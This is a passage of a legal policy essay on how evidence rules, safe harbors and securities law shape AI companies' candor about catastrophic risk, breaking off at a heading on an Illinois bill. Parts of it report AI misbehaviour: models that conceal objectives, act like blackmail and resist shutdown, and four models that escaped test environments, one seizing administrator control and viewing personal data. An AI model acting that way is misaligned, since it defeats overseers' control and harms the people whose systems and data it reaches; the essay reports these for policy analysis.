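A use restriction keeps a piece of evidence out of a lawsuit without blocking the lawsuit. American courts already apply several. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, for example, a plaintiff hurt by a machine cannot use the manufacturer's later redesign to prove negligence, because allowing that would discourage manufacturers from making their products safer. The plaintiff can still use the redesign for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the manufacturer denies it. A rule to protect candor about AI would apply the same reasoning to companies' warnings about risk.

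A privilege goes further than an ordinary use restriction because it lets the company refuse to hand over a document. A use restriction keeps the document from the jury, but the plaintiff's lawyers can still demand it in discovery, read it and use it to find other evidence. Neither makes the underlying facts secret. If an engineer writes in a privileged report that an alarm was switched off, the plaintiff cannot get the report but can ask the engineer under oath whether the alarm was off.

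American legislators and regulators have tried versions of this for computer failures, medical errors and near misses in the air.

| Scheme | Who speaks, and to whom | What the speaker gains | What a victim can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 (Y2K) disclosure act, 1998 | Any organization, to the public or to others in business | Plaintiffs cannot use a labeled disclosure to prove that it is true | All other evidence, and the disclosure itself for other purposes |
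| State apology laws, from 1986 | A doctor or hospital, to a patient or family | Plaintiffs cannot use an expression of sympathy or, in some states, of fault | Medical records, expert witnesses and, in most states, admissions of fault |
| Patient safety act, 2005 | A hospital or other provider, to a registered safety organization | The report is privileged and confidential | Medical records and other original documents |
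| Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1976 | A pilot, controller or mechanic, to NASA | No fine or license suspension for an accidental violation | Any evidence, though NASA removes names from the reports |

### The Y2K act

US Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) is the closest precedent for AI because it covered public statements about a technological danger whose size nobody knew. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might take 2000 for 1900. Banks and hospitals needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would fail, but companies told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that they hesitated to share such information because they feared lawsuits if it proved inaccurate. The act opens with a finding that worry about liability was impeding disclosure.

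The act had separate rules for statements that turned out true and those that turned out false. Suppose a software maker announced in 1999 that its billing program would fail. If the announcement was in writing, carried the label "year 2000 readiness disclosure" and had the company's approval, a customer who sued over the failure could not use it against the company "to prove the accuracy or truth" of its contents. If the maker instead announced that the program was ready and it then failed, a customer who sued over the false assurance had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was material and that the maker knew it was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless about its accuracy. The rule on false statements covered any form of communication, including interviews, while the rule on true ones covered only labeled documents.

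The act had many exceptions. Government agencies could still use a disclosure when enforcing the law. Consumers kept their full rights over statements in advertisements and sales offers made to them, and in securities suits the act did not cover company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Plaintiffs could still seek injunctions. They could also use a disclosure to show that a company was about to break a contract. FindLaw's *Year 2000* gives the example of a notice that the company would stop supporting a product after December 31, 1999, despite a maintenance contract covering it. A judge could lift the exclusion in cases of bad faith or fraud, or where a company had used the label for more than the act's purposes reasonably required. The protection applied to statements made through July 14, 2001.

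Federal agencies could offer stronger protection for information they requested from companies. If an agency designated its request under the act, it had to keep the answers from third parties, and nobody could use them "directly or indirectly" in a civil suit without the company's consent. A plaintiff who obtained the same information by other legal means could still use it.

A copy of the Y2K act would leave a large gap in an AI company's protection. The act stops a plaintiff from using a disclosure to prove that the disclosure is true. In the hospital case, the families want the chief executive's 10% estimate mainly to prove that the company knew of the risk, and nothing in the wording of the exclusion prevents that. The exclusion would therefore do little about recklessness and punitive damages, where a candid statement probably does the company the most harm. This gap mattered less in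 1998 because the companies that complained to the Senate were mainly afraid of being wrong. The interview would also fall outside the exclusion because it was spoken and had no label. FindLaw warned businesses at the time not to assume that the act gave "unqualified protection".

### Did the Y2K act make companies more candid?

Nobody seems to have measured the act's effect, and contemporary accounts disagree. Four months after it passed, the Senate committee's report *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) called disclosure poor in most industries. Companies most often cited fear of litigation and loss of competitive advantage. Either the protection was too new to change companies' habits, or their lawyers did not trust it. That month, two watchdog groups found that more companies were disclosing but most glossed over or ignored critical information, according to IR Impact's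 *Countdown continues* (1999).

John Koskinen, who led the president's Y2K council, was more positive. In *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (Koskinen 1999), he told Congress that the act's guarantee of confidentiality "substantially increases the likelihood of candid responses" to industry surveys. He had urged Congress to pass the act, so his praise alone is weak evidence. But he also reported that some companies had admitted in the surveys that they were behind their industry's goals, and that audits of electric utilities had found no major discrepancies. If he was right that confidentiality made companies more candid, the act worked through its confidential channel to the government rather than its protection for public statements.

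Companies were also under other pressure to speak. The SEC required public companies to disclose their readiness and took action against brokers who failed to report, and customers were asking too. The GAO, Congress's audit office, suggested that the council consider mandatory disclosure if its voluntary approach left gaps, and later surveys filled several of those gaps. Because these pressures coincided with the act, its own contribution is impossible to isolate.

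The Senate committee wrote in *Y2K Aftermath*, its final report of February 2000, that the full extent of the failures might never be known because companies had "no incentive" to report problems openly. The act, which was still in force, had made disclosure less risky, but a company whose billing system had double-charged its customers still had nothing to gain by announcing the error.

In April 2000 the sponsor of a cybersecurity bill called the Y2K act "successful" in the Congressional Record (2000) and proposed similar protection for companies that shared information about computer threats. A 2002 law on critical infrastructure adopted much of the idea. If a company voluntarily and in good faith gives the Department of Homeland Security nonpublic information about the security of critical infrastructure, nobody may use that submission directly in a civil suit without the company's written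 consent. An AI developer that privately warned the department about a weakness in hospital networks might already qualify for this protection, though the developer's own records would remain open to discovery.

### Apologies after medical errors

Apology laws provide better data, because states passed them at different times and researchers could compare malpractice claims before and after. Massachusetts passed the first in 1986, and by 2019, 39 states had one. Most protect only expressions of sympathy. In California, for example, a surgeon's "I'm sorry this happened to you" is inadmissible, but "I cut the wrong artery" is admissible. Colorado's law protects both kinds of statement.

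In *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu used a federal register of malpractice payments to compare states with and without apology laws. After a law passed, the number of resolved cases rose for a time, and the average payment for severe injuries fell. Ho and Liu concluded that the laws encouraged apologies, which helped the two sides settle disputes sooner.

Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and W. Kip Viscusi (2019) came to a different conclusion in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*. They used eight years of records from a malpractice insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. Apology laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly operate, but made no substantial difference for surgeons.

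The insurer's records are better data on whether people sue, because the federal register lists only claims that ended in a payment. Ho and Liu therefore could not see the claims that patients dropped or lost, and a temporary rise in resolved cases could mean either faster settlements or more claims. But the insurer's records cover a single specialty, which may not represent medicine as a whole. Both studies measured the laws' effect on litigation. Neither observed how often doctors apologized, so they don't show whether the laws made doctors more candid.

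McMichael and his coauthors suggest that an apology may tell a patient about an error the patient would never have noticed. A patient usually knows when an operation has gone wrong, but a missed diagnosis can stay hidden for years. The apology is inadmissible, but the patient can look for other evidence after hearing it. The formula for the cost of candor assumes that p, the chance of a harm that leads to a lawsuit, is constant, but an apology can raise it. Suppose an AI company's warning raises p from 1% to 1.1% because more victims realize what hurt them, while a perfect evidence rule keeps the chance of losing at 30%. With damages of $10 billion, the company's expected loss rises from $30 million to $33 million. The effect would be small for an attack that shuts down a hospital, because the harm is obvious, and larger for a chatbot that slowly harms its users.

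In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors, offering compensation when it judged the care unreasonable, and defending itself when it judged the care reasonable. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, or 36%, after the program began. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, or 65%, and the average cost of liability fell by more than half.

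Michigan had no apology law until 2011, so the health system achieved this without special legal protection for its doctors' admissions. The study does not establish that openness was the cause, because it covered a single institution and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. It also cannot separate the effect of the admissions from that of the money that came with them. An AI company would find the program hard to copy after a catastrophe. A hospital negotiates with one family at a time and knows roughly what each case is worth, whereas a developer might face claims from thousands of strangers at once.

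### Confidential reports from hospitals and pilots

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects a hospital's reports to experts but does not cover what it tells the patient. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, an independent, federally listed body that collects such reports and looks for patterns. The analysis is then privileged, so plaintiffs cannot obtain it in discovery or use it at trial. The hospital does not have to prove that it acted in good faith. A criminal court can admit the analysis in narrow circumstances.

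The privilege covers only material that the hospital prepares for the safety organization. The patient's chart, the bill and other original records are not privileged, even if the hospital sends the organization copies. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the act to withhold adverse incident reports that state law required them to keep. A privilege for voluntary AI reports would raise the same dispute wherever another law requires a report about the same incident.

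In 2019, 14 years after the act passed, the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a safety organization. Of those, 80% said the organization's feedback had helped them prevent further harm. The second figure reflects the hospitals' own judgment, and neither figure shows how many reports would have existed without the privilege.

This privilege would be riskier in AI than in medicine. A hospital has to keep a chart to treat the patient, so a record of the facts exists whether or not anyone later analyzes the error. But much of what an AI developer knows about a dangerous capability comes from tests it ran to look for danger. If the company ran those tests "for" a safety organization, it could argue that the results were privileged from the start, and the plaintiff would have no separate record to request. A careful statute would have to classify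 raw test results as original records. The privilege that Schwarcz and colleagues proposed for data breach investigations would raise a similar question about where analysis begins.

Aviation adopted a different solution after a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

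A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names from the report and publishes the lessons for others. If the FAA discovers the violation on its own, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no FAA violation in the previous five years. The program excludes accidents and crimes, so the FAA may use what a pilot reports about them.

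The system has collected more than two million reports, which shows that many professionals will report their own mistakes when the recipient cannot punish them and they benefit from reporting. But the number of reports doesn't show how complete the reporting is, because pilots have the most reason to report violations they expect the FAA to notice.

If applied to AI, the aviation system would cover near misses better than disasters. OpenAI's wiki incident would fit, since the agents being tested behaved alarmingly but did little measurable damage. The Hugging Face breach looks more like an accident. Reports would also be far less anonymous than they are in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of the model might identify the company to anyone in the field. The waiver is also limited, because it protects individuals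 from the regulator but doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits by passengers.

### What has been proposed for AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report risks, incidents and near misses to government, with some of the information also going to other developers and independent experts. It listed legal liability among the obstacles and added that a duty to disclose test results might discourage rigorous testing. In response, it proposed a safe harbor, modeled on environmental and financial regulation, for liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". The paper did not include draft legal text, and the phrase could mean either a limit on how the reports can be used in court or full immunity. Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from either.

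In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, collected public comments on AI accountability for a report. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) leaves open whether companies that disclose adverse incidents should get a safe harbor. Few commenters addressed safe harbors. Of those who did, some doubted that AI companies should have one for harm their systems cause, while a number supported protection for outside researchers.

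Proposals for legal protection have focused more on researchers than on companies. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, asked Congress to protect people who test commercial models without the developer's permission, since the developer can ban them or take legal action. That would reveal more risks, but companies would be no safer legally when they disclosed risks themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommended "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. A company might speak more openly to an auditor if the rule also protected what the company told the auditor. The recommendation does not cover a company's public warnings.

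The broadest call for legal protection came from a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modeling, reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Participants asked what would protect a developer, an evaluator or a government body that disclosed a way for AI to cause harm before anyone had a fix. They said that without protection, people may have strong reasons to suppress such information. The paper recommends a safe harbor for good-faith reporting but does not specify which legal claims it would affect or what would count as good faith. Participants also named NASA's system as a model for an independent body that could collect reports.

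Nobody seems to have proposed protecting what the leaders of AI companies say in public. The workshop's idea comes closest because it covers disclosure in general, though participants wanted detailed scenarios to go mainly to trusted technical bodies. The omission is understandable because executives have kept talking about catastrophe without protection. A regulator can also act on a confidential report about a specific weakness, but voters and hospitals do not see those reports.

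### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill. It borrows from the Y2K act but also covers spoken statements and stops plaintiffs from using a statement to prove what the company knew.

> (a) In a private lawsuit for damages, no one may offer a registered risk statement against the developer that made it, or against the developer's officers or employees, to prove that the risk was real or foreseeable, that the developer knew of it, or that the court should award punitive damages.
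>
> (b) A risk statement is a statement about catastrophic AI risk that a frontier developer, or a person speaking for it, makes to the public or to a government. The developer registers it by filing the words and the basis for them with the agency within 14 days. The agency publishes the filing, except for details that would help an attacker.
>
> (c) Subsection (a) does not apply if, when it made or registered the statement, the developer knew that the statement was false, knew that the harm at issue had already begun, or left out of the filing a fact that it knew made the statement seriously misleading.
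>
> (d) Subsection (a) does not protect test results, logs, internal messages or other records, and does not limit discovery.
>
> (e) A developer that uses a registered statement in its own defense loses protection for that statement.

Suppose the chief executive gives an interviewer an honest forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe. Within two weeks the company files the quotation with an explanation that the figure is a personal guess and that the main worry is that models can now break into poorly defended networks. After the attack on the hospital, the families cannot read either the interview or the filing to the jury, but they can use the filing to decide what to look for in the safety team's emails, which they can obtain in discovery. In the earlier example, speaking raised the company's chance of losing from 30% to 40%, which added $10 million to its expected liability. If the clause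 reduced the 40% to 32%, speaking would add only $2 million. The families' expected compensation would then be $32 million, compared with $30 million if the executive had said nothing.

The filing requirement matters because a risk estimate of "10%" without an explanation helps nobody prepare. The explanation might lead a hospital to check its network. Some executives would probably not register a vague remark that carries little legal risk anyway, but the public would lose nothing useful.

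Even so, the company's lawyers might tell the chief executive to keep quiet. The clause covers only private suits for damages, and much of the present pressure comes from other kinds of legal action. Florida's attorney general could still quote the interview, and so could the nonprofits that want an injunction against further development. The Y2K act had the same limits. Extending the clause to injunctions would remove some of the most direct evidence from the cases where a court has to decide whether a catastrophe is likely, so the narrower version seems right even though it encourages less candor.

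A company might try to pre-empt a lawsuit by registering a warning. Suppose it learns on Monday that its agents have entered a hospital's systems, and on Tuesday it registers a statement that AI agents "could in future" threaten hospitals. The clause would not protect that statement, because the company knew the harm had begun. Another company might register a list of 400 conceivable hazards every quarter, so that some entry always matches the next disaster. This would help it little in court. The list would be inadmissible, but it would not exist if the company had stayed silent, and the plaintiff could still use the company's emails and test results. If the company told the jury "we warned everyone", the plaintiff could use the list too. The list would mainly harm readers, who would have to find the serious warnings among the 400 entries. The agency could refuse filings that give no basis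 for a particular hazard, but it would then have to judge each filing.

Suppose a company announces that its new model "may give some help to skilled attackers" but doesn't mention that the model took over a simulated hospital network in nine of ten tests. The omission makes the announcement seriously misleading, so the law no longer keeps it out of court, and families suing the company can present it alongside the test results. The company can't justify the omission by saying the details would have helped attackers, because it could have put them in the unpublished part of its filing.

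This exception could also frighten honest companies. A developer runs thousands of tests, and after a disaster a lawyer can always find one that the filing omitted, so the clause requires the company to have *known* that the omission made its statement misleading. If any important omission ended the protection, the company's lawyers would be as nervous as before. Requiring clear and convincing evidence, as the Y2K act does, would make half-truths safer for companies. The right standard depends on how often companies mislead on purpose, which nobody knows.

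It would be better for Congress to pass such a clause than for a state legislature to do so. Federal courts generally follow the federal rules of evidence even when they decide claims under state law, so a statement that a company registered in California could still be used against it in federal court. Federal courts usually honor state privileges in those cases, but a privilege would also keep the plaintiff from seeing the document. Congress can bind both state and federal courts. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that keeps certain road-safety records out of trials in both.

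### What victims would lose

The main objection is that the protected statement may be a victim's best evidence, especially for punitive damages. It also seems perverse to let a company publicly disclose a danger and then stop injured people from telling a jury about that disclosure. Sympathy for doctors who apologize does not obviously extend to executives who kept building a product after warning about it.

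Supporters of a use restriction can reply that the families can still present evidence that is independent of the disclosure, such as server logs, test results, engineers' testimony and published science. If the company knew that its model could attack hospitals, an employee probably mentioned it in an email. And if fear would have kept the company silent without the restriction, the families would not have had the public statement as evidence anyway.

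The reply is weaker when the company keeps poor records. Breach investigators already deliver findings by telephone because lawyers fear discovery. A developer that did the same might leave no written record of what it knew except its public warnings, and the clause would then help that developer more than a careful competitor with full files. The clause would also hurt victims of less visible harms. As NTIA points out, people often cannot tell that an AI system harmed them, let alone prove it, and disclosures can help them make the connection. Unlike a privilege, though, the clause would let them read the disclosure and use it as a lead.

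The argument that victims lose nothing also fails for statements the company would have made anyway. Executives warned about extinction for a decade without legal protection, so making those old remarks inadmissible would take evidence from plaintiffs without leading companies to disclose anything new. The Y2K act did let companies label some earlier statements as protected if they gave notice within 45 days. A law for AI has no good reason to repeat that, and the sample clause covers old statements only if the company made them in the previous two weeks. Protection seems most justified for a new and specific warning that a company would otherwise have kept to itself, such as the memo about hospital networks.

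## Securities law and what AI companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about its risks. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a rulebook of the Securities and Exchange Commission, requires a section on the material factors that make the shares risky. The requirement covers annual reports and the prospectus, the document describing a company before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the size of the loss.

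Suppose the company whose chief executive sees a 10% chance of catastrophe decides to go public. Its lawyers can hardly leave that risk out of the prospectus. If they do, and the shares collapse after the hospital attack, investors will cite the chief executive's estimate. If the lawyers include the risk, the patients' families can quote the prospectus in their injury suits, because securities law doesn't restrict that use.

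### Half-truths and silence

Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements and half-truths, which are statements that mislead by omitting a material fact. Saying nothing about a subject is usually safer for a company than saying something incomplete. Macquarie Infrastructure, which stored heavy fuel oil and other liquids, did not tell investors about a United Nations shipping rule, adopted in 2016, that would shrink the market for that oil. In 2018 it revealed a drop in its storage business, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that SEC rules had required the company to discuss the trend.

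In 2024 a unanimous Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that breaking a duty to disclose does not by itself violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. An investor who sues under that part has to identify something the company said that the omission made misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared pure silence to a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to a child who says only that he had dessert.

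Suppose a public AI company's model escapes from a test environment. If the company says nothing, shareholders probably cannot sue under SEC Rule 10b-5(b), though the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements. If the company announces that it "tests every model in a sealed environment" and omits the escape, shareholders have a claim. (California's SB 53 separately bans misleading statements.) Companies therefore have a reason either to disclose more or to avoid making reassuring statements about safety. Many stay vague instead, because courts tend to treat statements such as "safety is our highest priority" as too general for an investor to rely on.

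The rules for a first sale of shares are much stricter. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, omits a material fact that the SEC's rules require.

| | Registration statement for an IPO | Statements after the company is public |
|---|---|---|
| Main basis for investors' suits | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
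| Fault that investors must prove | None, if they sue the company itself | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Omission of a fact that SEC rules require | Investors can sue | Investors can sue only if it makes another statement misleading |
| 1995 safe harbor for forecasts | Does not apply | Applies |

### The 1995 safe harbor

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 partly because companies said they avoided publishing forecasts for fear that shareholders would sue whenever one proved wrong. The act's safe harbor protects "forward-looking" statements in private securities suits. The term covers projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans for operations and products, statements about future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these.

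"We will finish new safeguards before we release our next model" counts as a forward-looking statement because it describes a plan. A claim about the present, such as "Our current model cannot break into hospital networks", does not count. The chief executive's 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is harder to classify. A catastrophe is neither a financial item nor a plan, but a lawyer could call the estimate an assumption behind the company's forecasts.

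One of the two ways a company can win is to label the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make the outcome differ from the forecast. The warnings must be specific to the business, so a general statement that technology is risky is not enough, but the company need not predict the exact factor that makes its forecast wrong. In most courts, such warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker knew it was false.

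A company with poor warnings still wins unless the plaintiff proves that the speaker, or an executive officer who approved the statement, actually knew it was false or misleading; recklessness isn't enough. In 2010 a federal appeals court found American Express's warnings about its risky bonds too vague, but the company won because the shareholders had not alleged enough to show that it knew its forecast was wrong.

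These protections mainly benefit optimistic statements. Investors rarely sue a company for being too pessimistic, so a warning of catastrophe needs little protection from their lawsuits. Under the act, however, the warning helps protect an optimistic forecast printed near it, which counts as a legal benefit of speaking in the formula for the cost of candor.

Congress excluded IPOs from the safe harbor for forecasts and limited it to companies that already file reports with the SEC. An AI company going public in 2026 has to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to cut forecasts and add warnings. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, companies often cite detailed risk factors to defend against fraud claims, and most kept their long lists after the SEC tried to reduce disclosure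 in 2020.

More invented numbers illustrate how much the warnings might be worth. Suppose the company in the hospital example sells $50 billion of shares and the attack wipes out a fifth of their value, or $10 billion. If a general warning in the prospectus cuts the chance that investors recover this loss from 30% to 10%, it saves the company 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.20, or $20 million. The warning also costs the company $10 million by strengthening the families' case, so it is still worth including.

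Now suppose the lawyers consider naming the exact weakness an attacker could exploit. That might add $30 million to the expected cost of the families' suit but save little more in investor suits, because the general warning already covers the subject. A company that compares costs this way will list every kind of disaster without describing any in detail.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. They fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists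 are normal in such documents, so the length is weak evidence of how much Anthropic worries. OpenAI also filed for an IPO in June, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026), but it does not appear to have made a prospectus public.

Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people "within our organization" share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes more specific passages, in which Anthropic writes that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. The company also says that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mills adds that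 AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

The company's leaders and staff have been blunter in public. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September, Ortutay reports, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. That month an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

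The closest passage Ortutay quotes from the prospectus warns that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It gives no probability or date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger to sound like a normal company.

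The lawyers had a legal reason to leave numbers out. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company omits material facts about the basis for it. If the prospectus gave a figure of 25%, investors would have reason to ask what Amodei had based it on and whether anyone at the company disagreed. The prospectus is still in some ways more informative than a probability alone, because its passages on concealment and safety research explain where the danger comes from.

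Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic warns investors that what it says in public about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". An AI company has therefore acknowledged in writing that speaking publicly about these dangers carries legal risk. This is weak evidence that the risk keeps the company quiet, though, since lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus and Amodei kept making such statements.

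"Gun-jumping" rules could also have silenced Anthropic's leaders. During an IPO, these rules restrict what a company may say outside the prospectus, because remarks that stir up interest in the shares can count as an illegal offer. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's IPO. Google added the full text to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy shares back. When Anthropic (2026) announced a draft filing in June, it gave only a few facts, in the form an SEC rule allows.

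Amodei still gave the September warning between that announcement and the public filing, so the rules evidently did not stop such talk. A forecast that AI agents might seize the internet is not much of a sales pitch, although some investors may take it as proof that the product is powerful. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said he would welcome changes to the rules, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

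### Risks that have already happened

In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business. By then it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained and misused such data. The full scale of the misuse became public in March 2018, and Facebook's shares fell. The SEC accused the company of presenting the risk as hypothetical when the misuse had already occurred, and in 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle.

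Shareholders also sued. A trial judge dismissed their case, but in 2023 a federal appeals court revived part of it. The court held that a warning about what "could" happen can mislead investors if the event has already happened, even if the company doesn't yet know how much harm will follow. Facebook argued that risk factors are about the future and that no reasonable investor reads them as a report on the past. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, so the appeals court's ruling stands. Another appeals court had earlier taken a view closer to Facebook's.

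Under the Facebook ruling, an AI company risks liability if it writes that "our models may escape their test environments" after one has escaped. A warning that presents a past event as hypothetical may also not count as "meaningful" cautionary language under the 1995 act, so the company could lose protection for its forecasts.

Anthropic reported several events as facts. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), the company disclosed for the first time that four models had broken out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Someone had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet during a test with an outside partner. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and viewed a person's personal data. Anthropic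 said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models tried to evade oversight. It also disclosed that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft.

These disclosures are the best evidence that securities law can make companies candid about specifics. They were new, unflattering, and useful to a plaintiff. Anthropic had other reasons to publish them, since OpenAI had disclosed six incidents in September and Anthropic markets itself as the careful company. But Section 11 would have made it expensive to describe escapes as only a possibility. A company can satisfy the rule with much less detail, though, by writing that it "has experienced, and may in future experience" incidents of some general kind.

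### What public companies leave out

In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested whether companies disclose AI risks before those risks cause harm. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages on AI risk into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the companies had filed reports both before and after, so the researchers could check whether each incident's type of risk appeared in those reports.

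In 950 cases, or 50%, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next report. In 845 cases, it disclosed the risk both before and after. In only 99 cases did it begin to disclose the risk afterward. In the other seven, it dropped a risk it had previously listed.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security vulnerabilities, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They left out the risk in 38 of 40 incidents that involved the concentration of power. Anthropic's prospectus does mention that risk. Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference arises because a harm matters to investors only if it costs the company money, and no particular person can sue over damage to democracy. A catastrophe at a hospital would lead to lawsuits, so the rules favor disclosing that risk.

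The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the test is lenient because one general sentence about AI errors counts as disclosure of every later error. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to cite them in revised risk factors, and companies themselves reported only 33. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialized.

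Earlier cybersecurity research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues suggests that risk disclosures can become less informative to investors. Companies that disclosed cyber risks were once more likely to suffer a breach later, but this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose the risk regardless of their exposure. The same may be happening with AI, which 12% of S&P 500 companies named as a material risk in 2023 and 72% did in 2025.

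The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and covers only incidents that reached the press, few of which were close to catastrophic. A missing disclosure also isn't necessarily illegal. One bad chatbot answer, for example, is probably immaterial to a company the size of Alphabet.

### The SEC's plans

The SEC is considering several changes that would loosen these rules. In February 2026, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) reported that Atkins had suggested protecting companies from shareholder suits over failing to report how a highly publicized event affected their business. If OpenAI had been a public company, the protection might have covered the Hugging Face breach, but not the wiki incident while it was still secret. Investors would lose the company's own account of the damage, though they would still know about the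 event.

The SEC proposed two sets of rules in May. One would simplify the categories that determine how much a company must disclose. The other would let nearly every US public company register shares in advance and sell them later (Dunshee, 2026). The SEC chairman also promised a later reform of Regulation S-K built around materiality (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*). There is no clear sign that any of these proposals would extend the 1995 act's safe harbor to IPOs, although the act lets the SEC create further exemptions.

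Extending the safe harbor would probably do little to make companies more candid about catastrophic risks. Warnings already carry almost no risk of a suit by investors, so the change would mainly protect optimistic claims, such as a forecast that safeguards will keep pace with the next model. It would also weaken the pressure that made Anthropic's lawyers so thorough. That pressure will fall anyway once the company is public, because *Macquarie* and the safe harbor will then apply to most of what it says, so its first prospectus may be more revealing than its later annual reports.

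On this evidence, securities law produces a lot of boilerplate and an occasional hard fact, usually about something that has already gone wrong. A rule requiring companies to report specific facts might work better. Injuries fell after American mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. An AI developer could likewise report how many times its models had reached systems outside a test, which would be harder to hide in 93 pages than another sentence about what may occur.

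## Immunity from lawsuits in exchange for published safety reports

The law requires mine operators to publish their injury records and gives them nothing in return. A legislature could instead offer AI developers immunity from paying for some or all of the harm their models cause if they publish safety information. Immunity bars the lawsuit or the damages regardless of the evidence, so the families in the hospital example could have every email the safety team wrote and still recover nothing.

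In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have given AI companies immunity from lawsuits over the worst disasters if they published safety reports. A few weeks later it dropped its support for the immunity provision, and the bill has since stalled.

### Illinois SB 3444

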